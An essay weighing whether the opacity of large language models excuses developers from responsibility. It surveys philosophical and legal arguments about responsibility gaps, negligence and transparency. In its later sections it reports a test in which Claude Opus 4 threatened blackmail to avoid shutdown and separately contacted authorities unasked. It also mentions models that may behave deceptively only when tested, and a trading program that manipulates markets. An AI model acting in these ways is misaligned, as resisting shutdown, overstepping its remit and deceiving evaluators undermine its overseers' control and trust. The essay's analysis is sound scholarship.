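# Whether the opacity of large AI models limits understanding or excuses developers from responsibility

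## What is opaque in a large model, and the argument built on it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies sell them as chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. The models' makers cannot explain most of what happens inside them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". More than a year later, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), leading figures in the industry still admitted much the same.

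When a model causes harm, this ignorance raises the question of who is responsible. Some people infer that a developer, the organisation that trains a model, cannot fairly be held responsible for output it could not predict. Others reply that developers choose the data, the training and when to release the model, and know enough about how their models behave to be responsible for the results. Still others agree that the models are unpredictable and think developers owe more care for that reason. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly nobody understands, so it helps to start with how developers make a model.

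### How developers make a model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates how much people decide when they build a large model. Many of its more than 150 pages describe choices behind Beam, which the company introduced in November 2026. The team started with 245 billion raw web pages and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. It sorted these by subject and filtered each subject by different rules. It chose a final mixture of about 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web text in other languages, totalling 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team also designed the architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that turns input into output, and the training objective, which in this first phase was to predict the next token. It then fine-tuned the model on chosen examples and used reinforcement learning,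 in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of this later training aimed to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, numbers that together determine what the model outputs. An automatic procedure, rather than anyone on the team, set their values.

The training procedure fits into 200 lines of code, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed in *microgpt*, a miniature language model with 4,192 parameters that learns from about 32,000 first names. The parameters start out as small random numbers. The program takes a name, such as "emma", and uses the current parameters to calculate how probable each possible next letter is. It then calculates the loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the letters that came next; zero would be perfect. For each parameter, it calculates whether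 a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then shifts the parameter a little in the direction that should lower the loss. After 1,000 rounds, each with another name, the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the result of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, and the program generates plausible new names such as "kamon" and "vialan". Like real names, these often start with a consonant, although nobody programmed that rule. Commercial models need far more data, parameters and engineering, but according to Karpathy the core algorithm is the same.

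### What a single parameter does

Karpathy explains the effect of a slight increase with two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and a result L = a × b + a, which is 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, because L changes by b + 1 times the change in a. If b were −1, the same change to a would have no effect on L, and if b were −5, it would lower L by 0.004. The effect of changing a therefore depends on b, which also keeps changing during training.

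In Beam, hundreds of billions of other parameters and the user's text take the place of b. Most of Beam's layers contain 256 groups of parameters called "experts", and the model uses only eight of them in each layer for any one token. A parameter in one of the other 248 has no effect on how that layer processes the token, but may have a large effect on how it processes the next token.

A person who looks at one parameter usually cannot say in advance, in general terms, what changing it will do, such as "raising this number makes the answers ruder". But a computer can find the effect by changing the number, running the model again and comparing the results. Training even depends on calculating, at every step, how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss.

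The word "usually" allows for a few exceptions. Researchers have identified single parameters, which they call super weights, that a whole model critically depends on. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms them in two versions of OLMo, an openly documented model. In Gemma-2-9B-it, however, setting the largest parameters to zero did no harm, so size alone does not show that a parameter is critical.

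### Parameters, mechanisms and tendencies

Understanding a model can mean knowing what a parameter does, what mechanism produced a particular output, or how the model tends to behave, and a person can know one of these without the others. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) retells the case of an image classifier that recognised wolves remarkably well. Researchers found that it was picking out snow, because the wolves in its training photographs mostly stood in snow. The classifier's success rate on such photographs describes how it tends to behave, while its reliance on snow is a mechanism, which the researchers could report without explaining any individual parameter. Anyone who knows about this reliance can predict that the classifier will do badly with a wolf indoors, which a high score on more snowy photographs would not have revealed.

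Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company could have measured both figures without looking at the model's parameters. They give a fair idea of what to expect over thousands of conversations. About one in nine harmful requests gets through on tests like these, but the figures can't be used to predict which ones.

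Mechanisms are harder to understand. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, Rane thinks it unlikely that even its creators can know exactly what went wrong, because the cause is a mixture of the input, the training data, the learned parameters, the architecture and the safety checks. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't solve this, since its answer can be persuasive and still misdescribe what happened inside the model. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it, has made partial progress on this problem.

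Amodei's sentence does not distinguish between these levels. It is plainly right about most parameters and many mechanisms. It is much less clearly right about tendencies, and a company that publishes refusal rates is claiming to know something about them.

### Where the opacity comes from

A model can also be opaque to different people for different reasons. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone distinguishes technical complexity, a literacy gap and deliberate secrecy. Technical complexity can prevent even the engineers from understanding a system. With a literacy gap, specialists could understand the system, but the people it affects and their lawyers cannot. With deliberate secrecy, an organisation withholds what it knows. Cofone considers secrecy the most consequential of the three and finds most of the usual justifications for it weak. Cofone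 also argues that even when a system is technically complex, engineers can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs.

Simon Chesterman's *AI's “Black Box” Problem* makes nearly the same distinctions and asks which kind of opacity is new to the law. Courts already know how to deal with trade secrets, and they call experts when a matter is merely complicated. They have no established way to deal with a system that is opaque by nature. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. A judge could have ordered the programmers to disclose everything they knew without getting an explanation of those strategies.

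Technical opacity also comes in different kinds. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of work on explaining language models, uses the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity of training and opacity of representation. Opacity of training comes from complicated data preparation and tuning of settings, and better records could often reduce it. Opacity of representation lies in the way a network stores what it has learned across its parameters, and Boge considers it irreducible. Herrera also points out that an explanation has to suit its audience, because a developer hunting for a fault needs a quite different one from a patient using a diagnostic chatbot.

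The Beam report shows how these sources combine in practice. Reflection AI publishes the proportions of its training data but keeps the program that extracted text from web pages proprietary. Much of what it does publish is unreadable without training in the field. Beam is also an open-weight model, meaning the company releases its 501.3 billion parameters, but having them does not tell anyone what most of them do.

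### Answering for a harm

Accountability means having to answer for a harm, whether by taking the blame, paying compensation or explaining oneself to an authority. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that deciding who is to blame and deciding who must compensate require different information, and that answering one question does not settle the other. The law already separates the two questions in some cases. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing blameworthy.

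The two legal routes to compensation that matter most here are negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. In Rane's summary, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless, so a defendant who took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue against a single regime for AI. They would apply negligence to some uses and harms, and strict liability, product liability or new legislation to others.

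Foreseeability matters mainly in negligence law. It tests whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, and it exists because it seems unfair to hold people liable for freak accidents. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, notes that American courts apply it when deciding whether the defendant had a duty, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough linked to the injury. Abungu imagines an AI agent that runs a home's appliances and starts a fire by switching on the stove while the resident is asleep. The resident's lawyer will describe the risk broadly, as the danger that an agent controlling a stove may burn someone. The developer's lawyer will describe the precise chain of events and argue that no one could have foreseen it.

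### The excuse, step by step

The developer's side of that exchange rests on an argument that people seldom write out in full. In numbered steps it runs:

1. Engineers cannot predict the effect of individual parameters.
2. So they cannot predict the model's outputs.
3. Nobody answers for what they could not predict.
4. So developers do not answer for the outputs of their models.

Andreas Matthias made a philosophical version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* in 2004, long before today's language models. Matthias wrote that the maker or operator of a learning machine can in principle no longer predict what it will do, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. On this view, there is a responsibility gap when the machine causes harm, because no person can fairly be blamed. The argument draws on two conditions that philosophers commonly place on moral responsibility, which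 are roughly that the person could steer what happened and could know about it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Step 3 in the list relies on knowledge, but a defender can make the same argument from control.

Abungu expects developers to make a more modest argument in court, pleading that they took reasonable care and could not have imagined the outcome. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), Rane had already rejected the idea that the legal concept of foreseeability could absolve the people behind a model, while acknowledging that it first appears to. Users have tried the excuse as well. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a study of AI errors in legal work, some attorneys whom courts sanctioned have offered a "black box" defence.

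The steps of the argument are different kinds of claim. Step 1 is about parameters and step 2 is about outputs, and the "so" between them assumes that behaviour can be predicted only by working up from the parameters. Step 2 could mean that engineers cannot predict the exact words a model will produce, or that they cannot predict what kinds of thing it will produce. Step 3 is a moral or legal rule, so no experiment on a model could confirm or refute it. A person might accept the rule for blame but reject it for compensation. It also does not specify how much understanding is enough. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes that accountability requires understanding appropriate to the responsibility, along with access to evidence and the authority to decide. Following the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, the paper also warns that people given responsibility for a system without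 enough control over it can become a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame.

People who make this excuse often also claim that we cannot regulate what we do not understand. In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor calls this the "fallacy of inscrutability" and warns against it, noting that some effective safety measures, such as filtering a model's responses, do not require looking inside it. The claim needs separate treatment because a regulator can act before any harm occurs and without finding anyone at fault. Someone who doubts the value of lawsuits may still support regulation. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event inadequate by itself, partly because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks, and calls for regulation in advance.

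### Which steps each position accepts

Those who hold that opacity is a real limit and weakens responsibility accept every step of the argument, at least in the form Matthias gave it. In a milder version, responsibility shrinks by degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias roughly this way, saying that the less people can directly control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This position does not require the further claim about regulation.

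Those who see opacity as a pretext accept step 1 but reject step 2. Cofone concedes that engineers often cannot say exactly why an input produced an output, but holds that they can still know and disclose how a system performs, and that this is enough for scrutiny. The study of legal errors also rejects step 2 when it classes fabricated material as a foreseeable engineering risk. Cofone rejects the claim about regulation too, and calls opacity a governance problem with governance solutions.

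Those who hold that opacity is real and increases the developer's duty accept step 1 and much of step 2, but dispute step 3. Rane argues that ordinary people should not have to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because it is too unlike human behaviour, whereas the creators know to expect unexpected behaviour and have the means to investigate it. Abungu adds that developers caused much of the unpredictability through abstraction choices, which are design decisions that give up insight into a system, or control of it, in exchange for performance. Abungu argues that it would be inequitable to let developers use that unpredictability as a defence. Kiener also denies the conclusion, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

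## The view that opacity is a real limit and weakens responsibility

This view depends on a factual claim, that developers understand large models too poorly to predict or control what the models do, and on a rule, that people are not responsible for what they could not predict or control. Matthias accepts both, but many people accept only the factual claim. Amodei makes that claim forcefully in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. None of the three argues for excusing developers.

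### Grown rather than built

Amodei contrasts generative AI with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually gets right. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their developers are like a gardener who picks the species, water, light and trellis, which decide roughly where the plant grows, but who cannot predict its exact shape.

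Opacity makes safety faults hard to find. Developers can put filters on a model, but users can trick it in a huge number of ways, known as jailbreaks, and the only way to discover one is to try it. Testing is also unreliable for detecting deception, since a deceptive model may behave well during the test. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. On this account, a careful developer could test a model at length and still release it with a serious fault.

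Yudkowsky and Soares compare modern models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. They say its engineers could have explained exactly what each number in the program meant, including the many it generated as it ran, and could have predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's play. They estimate that language models are currently understood less than a thousandth as well, but admit that they did not calculate the figure.

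They also explain why knowing the training procedure does not help much. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to know about the gears, so an answer about quantum fields is useless, even if it is true. Engineers know all the arithmetic inside a language model, but that is like knowing the physics of the differential without knowing what its gears do.

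Few specialists dispute any of this. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later acknowledged under questioning that it was untrue. The firm was responding to advocates of AI safety guidelines, and it denied that models are opaque rather than using opacity as an excuse.

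The Deep Blue comparison is weaker support for excusing developers than it first appears. Deep Blue's engineers understood every number in it but could not predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Understanding a program's parts is therefore not enough to predict its output. But the engineers knew that Deep Blue would only ever output a legal chess move, which could not injure anyone. A language model can output any text, and an agent can act on it. The better argument for excusing developers is therefore the wide range of possible harms, which would remain a problem even if someone could label every parameter.

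Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat opacity as an excuse. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He calls for more interpretability research and a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He advises against requiring companies to scan the inside of their models for now, because the methods are too immature to specify in law. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt to the development of more powerful AI, consider the same ignorance dangerous. The gardening comparison doesn't excuse developers either. Someone who plants a willow next to a neighbour's drains cannot say which pipe the roots will enter, but the neighbour would probably still hold them responsible for the damage.

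### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias wrote about elevators, robot pets and Mars rovers, and described much the same change two decades before Amodei. Programmers had once written every line of a machine's behaviour. Now they were becoming creators of "software organisms" that they could not check for errors. The argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
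2. The maker of a learning machine cannot know what it will do in a particular situation, because it changes its own rules as it operates.
3. For the same reason, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over what it does.
4. So neither of them is responsible for the harm it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

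Matthias applies the first premise to ordinary machines. A manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. This can happen if a technician on Earth, steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay, loses it in a hole through no fault of their own.

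Premises 2 and 3 are about what happens when the machine learns. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator's program will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time. But the program learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this one, or warned the building's owner about it in a manual.

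Premise 2 must be revised to fit today's language models, most of which do not keep adjusting their parameters after release. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) explains that a model's reply depends on its fixed parameters, the text of the prompt and the procedure that picks among the likely next words. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use, which the elevator's manufacturer could not do. A defender of Matthias can answer that the variety of prompts now makes behavior hard to predict, as learning did in the elevator. Matthias argued that makers hand over part of their control to a machine's operating environment, and that they typically cannot predict that environment's influence when many people use the machine. Bertina and Shakeri add that many products store notes on earlier conversations, so a chatbot's behavior can change with use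 even though its parameters stay the same.

A more serious weakness is that Matthias concedes in a footnote that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but too quickly dismisses this as no help. In Matthias's example, knowing that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a given elevator will make no errors. But a manufacturer who has that figure and sells 1,000 elevators can expect about 30 of them to fall short, without knowing which. Reflection AI is in a similar position with its figures for harmful requests.

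One of Matthias's own examples shows the problem. A program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images is designed to miss fewer cancers, which means it gives more false alarms. Its programmers chose to let more healthy people receive a frightening diagnosis, though they cannot name those people in advance. Matthias says that the programmers did the best they could and so are not to blame. If they are blameless, as they may well be, it is because they made a defensible trade-off, and the unpredictability of each diagnosis has little to do with it.

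In another footnote, Matthias writes that the elevator's manufacturer may still be responsible for selling it if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. So Matthias would also not excuse a developer who conceals a known risk.

The argument is strongest when applied to a developer who tested carefully, warned customers of the remaining risks and had good reason to release the model. If the model then gives someone a harmful answer that nobody could have identified beforehand, it seems unfair to blame the developer as we would blame a person who wrote that answer. Whether the developer should pay for the damage is a separate question. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he gives no separate argument that the developer should not pay.

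Accepting the excuse does not always favour developers, because it can also be a reason not to use their systems. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) recounts the philosopher Robert Sparrow's similar 2007 argument about autonomous weapons. Sparrow agreed that at some point programmers are no longer responsible for what such a weapon does, and concluded that using these weapons is unethical because nobody could be held responsible for their actions.

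### Bathaee on intent and causation

The legal version of the argument is mostly about proof. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) points out that much of American law depends on what a person intended or could foresee. Courts infer this from emails, memos and testimony. When an opaque system makes the decisions, there may be no such evidence.

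One of Bathaee's examples is a trading program built from neural networks. Its designer gives it stock prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and sets it the goal of making a profit. Within months it is making money. It places many orders and withdraws some, and it has started to retweet news articles before and after its trades, for reasons the designer cannot work out. Then a stock it often trades crashes within seconds, and the program profits. Investors sue, alleging that it manipulated the market with phantom orders and spread false statements through its retweets.

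Securities fraud requires scienter, roughly an intent to deceive or a reckless disregard for the truth. The designer replies that the program's only instruction was to make a profit, which is lawful, and that the retweeting came as a surprise. Bathaee contrasts this with the case of Michael Coscia, a trader convicted of spoofing, which means placing orders and withdrawing them to move the price. Coscia used a conventional program, and its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". A neural network contains no such instruction, and it can behave this way without anyone having asked for it.

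Bathaee thinks that tests of causation fail in a similar way, because if even a system's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either, and so nobody can meet the foreseeability test in a negligence case. The severity of the problem depends on the system. Experts can probe what Bathaee calls a weak black box and roughly rank the factors that influence it, but they cannot do even that with a strong one.

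The point about intent is convincing, because laws that require proof of a purpose are hard to apply when no person had that purpose. The point about causation is weaker, because a court can examine the decision to release the system as well as the system's own decisions. The designer of the trading program could not foresee its strategy, but had given it money to trade with, a public account to post from and no goal except profit. The designer could have asked what harm a program might do with these.

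Later in the article, Bathaee rejects opacity as an excuse. Bathaee considers the immunity it gives a defect in the law, since the most harmful conduct could escape liability whenever a machine engages in it. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. If a person supervises an opaque system, courts should ask whether that person was justified in relying on it. If the system runs unsupervised, its creator or user should bear the risk, even for effects they neither intended nor foresaw, and deploying it without understanding it may be enough to show a lack of reasonable care. Bathaee agrees with Matthias that the old tests fail and proposes changing them.

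### Users, suppliers and small developers

Other arguments for the excuse concern fairness among the people involved, and the most persuasive is about users who steer a model on purpose. Someone who spends an hour coaxing dangerous instructions out of a chatbot contributes much more to that output than someone who asked an innocent question, and deserves more of the blame. Amodei's point that developers find jailbreaks only by trial supports this argument, because no developer can try them all. But the argument doesn't cover ordinary use. Bertina and Shakeri write about lonely and anxious people who consult chatbots on their health and relationships. These users feel that they are talking to a counsellor, while responsibility for the advice is dispersed among model designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves. Bertina and Shakeri present this as a problem for the users,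 so it would be odd to use it to defend the companies.

Dividing the blame between companies is difficult too. According to a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, when an automated system makes decisions about people's lives, it is hard to make a clear case against either the institution that uses it or the team that built it, or to say what percentage of the blame each deserves. Johnson discusses this as the problem of "many hands". After an accident, investigators ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them, and each party answers for its own contribution. This works less well with an opaque model, because the investigators may find no faulty part. Even so, the difficulty of dividing responsibility is no reason to think that the parties have none.

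Bathaee argues that strict liability would shut out small developers because only companies with large balance sheets could take the risk, and that detailed transparency rules would also favour large firms. This worry about competition is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for reducing small developers' responsibility. When a small developer cannot pay for the harm its model does, the injured person bears the cost, and that person is often less able to afford it than the developer.

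The argument from control is stronger for developers of open-weight models. Matthias noted that some machines act beyond their creator's sight, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later and may be unable to step in. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, fine-tune it and run it privately. The developer cannot watch what these people do or recall the copies. If someone removes the model's refusals and uses it for fraud, the developer has no control over it at that point. But the developer chose to publish the parameters, knowing that it would lose this control.

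### Philosophers who deny the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that there is a gap, some accept it but see little cause for concern, and some accept it and are worried. Daniel Tigard, who belongs to the first group, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Calling someone responsible for an action can mean that it reflects badly on their character, that they owe others an explanation, or that others would be right to blame or punish them. The engineer who could not have predicted the executive's wait might still owe the executive an account of how the elevator works and why the company chose that design.

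Matthias could grant all this. Matthias (2004) says that calling someone responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain themselves or that they are a proper target for resentment and blame. If the engineer owes an explanation but deserves no blame, there is still a gap in the second sense. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci also object to dismissing the gap as a false problem. They want people to design systems for "meaningful human control", so that the systems' behavior stays in line with the relevant human reasons (2021). That suggests that designers can make the gap larger or smaller, which is close to Deborah Johnson's objection.

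Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. A gap would open only if people decided to release machines that nobody can understand or control, and also decided to accept that nobody answers for what the machines do. The first decision does not force them to make the second. Johnson also thinks that writers such as Matthias treat technical development as if its course were fixed, when funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all push it in different directions. In 2014 Johnson cited a US Department of Defense report that suggested robots would support human decisions more than act autonomously. Companies have since put increasingly independent agents on the market, so they have largely made the first decision, but whether people will accept that nobody answers for what these agents do is still undecided.

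By 2022, Johnson thought the debate had moved on from the responsibility gap to practical ways of making people accountable. Johnson's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) describes accountability as a social practice in which a public expects certain people to explain their conduct and can impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Such expectations can also develop around opaque systems. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, states that institutions should answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached those decisions. That principle is about institutions that use algorithms, and extending it to those that build them would require a further argument.

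The best reply to Johnson is that a society can hold developers responsible for their models and still be unjust in doing so, which was Matthias's worry. Several precedents that critics cite, like an employer's liability for a careless employee, do not address this worry because they concern compensation and do not settle whether blame requires control.

A better objection builds on Johnson's point about choice. We blame drunk drivers even if they had no control over the car when it crashed, because they chose to get drunk and then drive. Similarly, a developer who chose to release a model knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour can be to blame for what followed. But this objection works only if the earlier choice was wrong. A surgeon who performs a risky operation for good reasons, with the patient's consent, is not to blame when it fails. Matthias believed that machines which diagnose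 disease or explore other planets are worth their errors, and a developer may be able to say the same of a language model. The developer would then have to show that releasing this model, with these safeguards and for these uses, was reasonable given how little anyone understood about it.

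## The view that opacity serves as a pretext

Other critics agree that nobody can say what most parameters do, but they think developers know a great deal about the systems they build, could find out more, and plead ignorance when it suits them. This view is older than large language models and began as a complaint about ordinary software, which programmers wrote line by line.

### Bugs and scapegoats

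The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), warned that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She described four barriers to accountability. One is the problem of many hands, which Johnson also discusses. Another is that software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in the licence. The other two, treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, are closer to the argument from opacity.

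Every large program contains bugs, as programmers have long said, but Nissenbaum objected to the inference that bugs are natural hazards for which nobody has to answer. She, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues later pointed out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that ideas about which bugs are inevitable change over time. Once programmers have a tool that catches a certain kind of error, leaving such an error in a program looks careless. So when a company calls a bug unavoidable, it is claiming that its engineers could not have caught it with the tools they had, and an expert can check that claim.

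People blame the computer most readily when it has taken over a person's job, because they look for a culprit in that role and find a machine. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the death, but it had no intentions and was fired by a person.

Machine learning makes it easier for developers to excuse a mistake as either an expected error or a bug. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time in tests. If it does equally well in clinics, its developers can dismiss a missed cancer as one of the errors they expected. If it does worse, they can call the lower accuracy a bug. Either way, nobody takes responsibility for the missed cancer. Cooper and colleagues reply that the error rate results from human decisions, such as what data to use and whether 94% was good enough.

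They also concede that although calling an error a "bug" may have been an obvious ploy in 1996, it is more plausible today that some errors are inherent in the technology, because machine learning is statistical. A 6% error rate might be the best anyone can achieve, and better than most doctors manage. As with Matthias's lung cancer program, the makers could then argue that the errors were worth accepting, but they would need to produce their figures.

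### Understanding a system without tracing each step

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. In Kroll's view, people who call a system a black box focus on the machinery when they should focus on whoever chose to use it for a particular purpose. Kroll reasons that whoever made that choice must have had some reason to think the system would work, and that others can examine that reason.

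Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its calculations. The first is to examine its design, including its purpose, how its designers meant to achieve it, and which alternatives they rejected and why. The second is to examine its behaviour by recording its inputs, its outputs and their effects on people. An advertising company often cannot say why it showed a particular advertisement to a particular person, but it knows how often people click because its income depends on clicks. Companies measure what matters to them, so a company with no figures on the harm its system does has probably not tried very hard to get them.

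Looking at design can also reveal a fault that accuracy figures do not show. Kroll imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. The pattern may be real, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could buy a suit just to get approved. A reviewer who knows what the model is for can reject it for these reasons without knowing how it combines its inputs.

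This works best for systems with a definite job. A reviewer can check whether a credit model predicts repayment, but a chatbot is supposed to respond helpfully to almost anything, and nobody has specified every acceptable reply. Kroll's account of safety engineering offers a partial solution. Aircraft designers start from properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control moves the right part of the plane, and may fit several motors in case one fails. The developer of Abungu's home agent cannot guarantee that the model will never output an instruction to light the stove, but can design the agent so that the stove stays off until someone in the kitchen presses a button.

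Kroll is harsher on developers than this argument requires. Kroll calls inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and says people who deploy inadequate technology commit malpractice. Kroll also rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, noting that we hold doctors to a standard of care even though they lack perfect foresight. The comparison is fair, but a standard of care also protects developers who meet it.

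Cofone turns the same idea into questions that a customer or regulator could ask. "It's too complex" does not answer the question of how many people a system approved or turned down, and "it's proprietary" does not answer a question about error rates. Anyone who has kept records can produce these figures. In Cofone's main example, a health insurer's program for predicting how long patients would need care, the revealing figures were in the company's own records. A customer can also ask what a system optimises for. Predicting what patients will cost is different from predicting what care they need, and choosing between the two requires no knowledge of parameters.

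Companies sometimes say they must keep what their systems measure secret because people would otherwise game them. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can change what the system measures, can do it easily, and don't really improve their standing in the process. If a lender reveals that it looks at years of payment history, for example, borrowers who want to look better have to pay their bills, which really does improve their standing.

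Cofone's questions are harder to put to the developer of a chatbot, because a conversation does not end in an approval or a denial. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error and then look for examples. Rare errors are especially hard to find. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts will probably miss it. But if the chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, about 100 of them will include this error, and the company that runs it is much better placed than anyone else to notice.

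### Decisions presented as mysteries

In *The Black Box Myth* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio applies the argument to chatbots. Salvaggio grants that the inside of the network is opaque and that Amodei described it accurately. But the company decides what data to train on, how to judge its quality and what safety measures to add. It may also alter a user's text before the model processes it, or the reply before the user sees it. And it writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Elon Musk had promised that the chatbot Grok would seek the truth about the universe. In Salvaggio's view, Grok was distinctive at launch because of a request in its system prompt for "truthful and based insights". A person wrote that request, and the company could publish it without any progress in interpretability.

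Salvaggio also thinks that companies make their models seem stranger than they are. In one test, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to shut the model down and was cheating on his spouse. The model threatened blackmail 84% of the time. In another test, the researchers told the model to "act boldly" in service of its values, and it wrote to the government and a news site about apparent fraud in a drug trial. Salvaggio finds neither result surprising, since the model was producing text to suit the scenario. Salvaggio also argues that a sense of mystery has commercial value, because customers who weren't in awe of a product its maker cannot control would see it as shoddy.

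Salvaggio says the blackmail test left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown. This makes the result seem unsurprising in hindsight, but it does not explain why the model chose blackmail 84% of the time instead of, say, 20%. Salvaggio's claim that whatever is most common in the training data will be most common in the output is too simple, because reinforcement learning can favour answers that were rare in the original data. Salvaggio's argument about system prompts and data is stronger, because a company can say what it chose even if it cannot say exactly what effect the choice had.

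The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accuses AI companies of deliberately producing ignorance. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", after the historian Robert Proctor's word for the strategic production of ignorance. In her abstract for Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture*, Nelson says that the companies blur epistemic uncertainty, which more research could resolve, with stochastic uncertainty, which concerns things that are inherently unknowable. For example, a chatbot usually picks its next word partly at random, so nobody can say exactly what it will tell a given user. But a developer can test whether it gives dangerous medical advice more often in Spanish than in English.

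Companies also keep some information private. *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, a listener's account of another talk by Nelson, cites internal monitoring logs and unpublished results from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A company that says "nobody knows how the model will behave" might mean that the behaviour is random, that it has not looked, or that it has looked and would rather not say. Only the last is concealment, though not looking may still be careless.

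Even randomness is less of an obstacle than it seems. Kroll points out that engineers can design any computer system, including one that uses random numbers, to make its behaviour reproducible. An investigator with the right records could then replay a harmful conversation, changing one thing at a time to see when the harmful reply disappears. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a tumour-detection model whose performance can change noticeably with the order of its training examples. Its makers might blame a missed tumour on chance, but they could have trained several versions and compared them.

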